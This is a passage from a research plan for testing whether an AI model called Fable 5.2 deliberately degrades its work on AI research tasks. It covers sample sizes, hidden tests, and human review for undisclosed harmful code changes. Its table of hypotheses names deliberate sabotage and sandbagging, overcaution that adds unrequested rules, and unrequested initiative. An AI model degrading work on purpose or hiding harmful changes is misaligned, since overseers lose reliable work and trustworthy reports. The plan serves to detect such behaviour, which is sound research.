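To measure the limits from training, she compares Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5 on 150 specialized AI research tasks and 150 tasks from other fields, running each task four times per model. In both groups, she should choose tasks that Opus 5.5 solves about 60% of the time, so that Fable 5.2 has room to score higher. If Fable 5.2 leads by 15 points in other fields but only by one point in AI research, its training has lowered its AI research score by about 14 points. The experiment could detect a reduction of about 10 points with 80% power.

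For the comparison of purposes, suppose Fable 5.2 solves 70% of the tasks when the purpose is neutral, and the smallest drop worth reporting is 10 points. A public accusation calls for a strict standard, such as a significance threshold of 0.01 and 90% power. Meeting it would take about 675 sessions per arm if the sessions were independent. Because both arms use the same tasks, the planned 600 should be enough if runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the effect varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, and wordings shift the success rate with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the purpose makes no difference, the 90% confidence interval for the gap would be about plus or minus 4 points, which is narrow enough to rule out a large effect.

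The main outcome is whether the code passes hidden tests, run by a program that isn't given the task's purpose. Zafar recommends recording a third result besides pass and fail, for cases where the check did not run or finish. Sessions that hit the time limit should also have their own category. The limit should be several hours for the longest tasks, because Anthropic's account of overcaution concerns long tasks. The experimenter should record time, turns and tokens separately from success.

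Hidden tests would miss changes like the ones Kozloski described, so human reviewers should also read the code. They need to see the user's request, with the purpose replaced by a neutral phrase and the file names standardized. They should mark every harmful or unrequested change, then check whether Claude's summary mentioned it. Undisclosed harmful changes that appear mostly in the AI arm would be the best evidence of sabotage.

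The explanations then predict different results for Fable 5.2:

| Explanation | Same code, AI purpose | AI research compared with other fields | Changes nobody asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | No effect | Same lead over Opus 5.5 in both | Rare |
| Overcaution | Little effect | Long tasks suffer in both | Extra rules and restrictions in both |
| Unrequested initiative | Little effect | Same lead in both | Common in both |
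| Limits from training | No effect | Lead shrinks in AI research | Rare |
| Deliberate degradation | Lower success | Lead shrinks in AI research | Harmful, undisclosed and mostly in the AI arm |

Several explanations may be true at once. Fable 5.2 almost certainly has some training limits, since Anthropic says so, and it could also be overcautious. The AI purpose may also trigger a switch to an Opus model, which could lower the success rate but would be visible to the user. The experimenter should keep switched sessions in their assigned arm, then report how much of the gap remains in sessions without a switch. Dropping the switched sessions from the start would make the two arms unequal, because it would remove mostly the AI sessions closest to frontier work.

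The whole plan takes 6,000 sessions, about seven times as many as Du's study. She should publish the rules for selecting tasks, the main outcome measure and the analysis plan before the first session, and keep the tasks private until all sessions are finished.

Agents working alone may behave differently than they do with a researcher who corrects them, so a smaller experiment with people would be a useful second step. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a model fine-tuning script. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The pilot had no task unrelated to AI, so it could not show whether Fable 5 would have helped even more on one. Adding such a task, and randomly assigning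 people to both a model and a task, would show whether Fable 5.2's advantage shrinks when the work is AI research.
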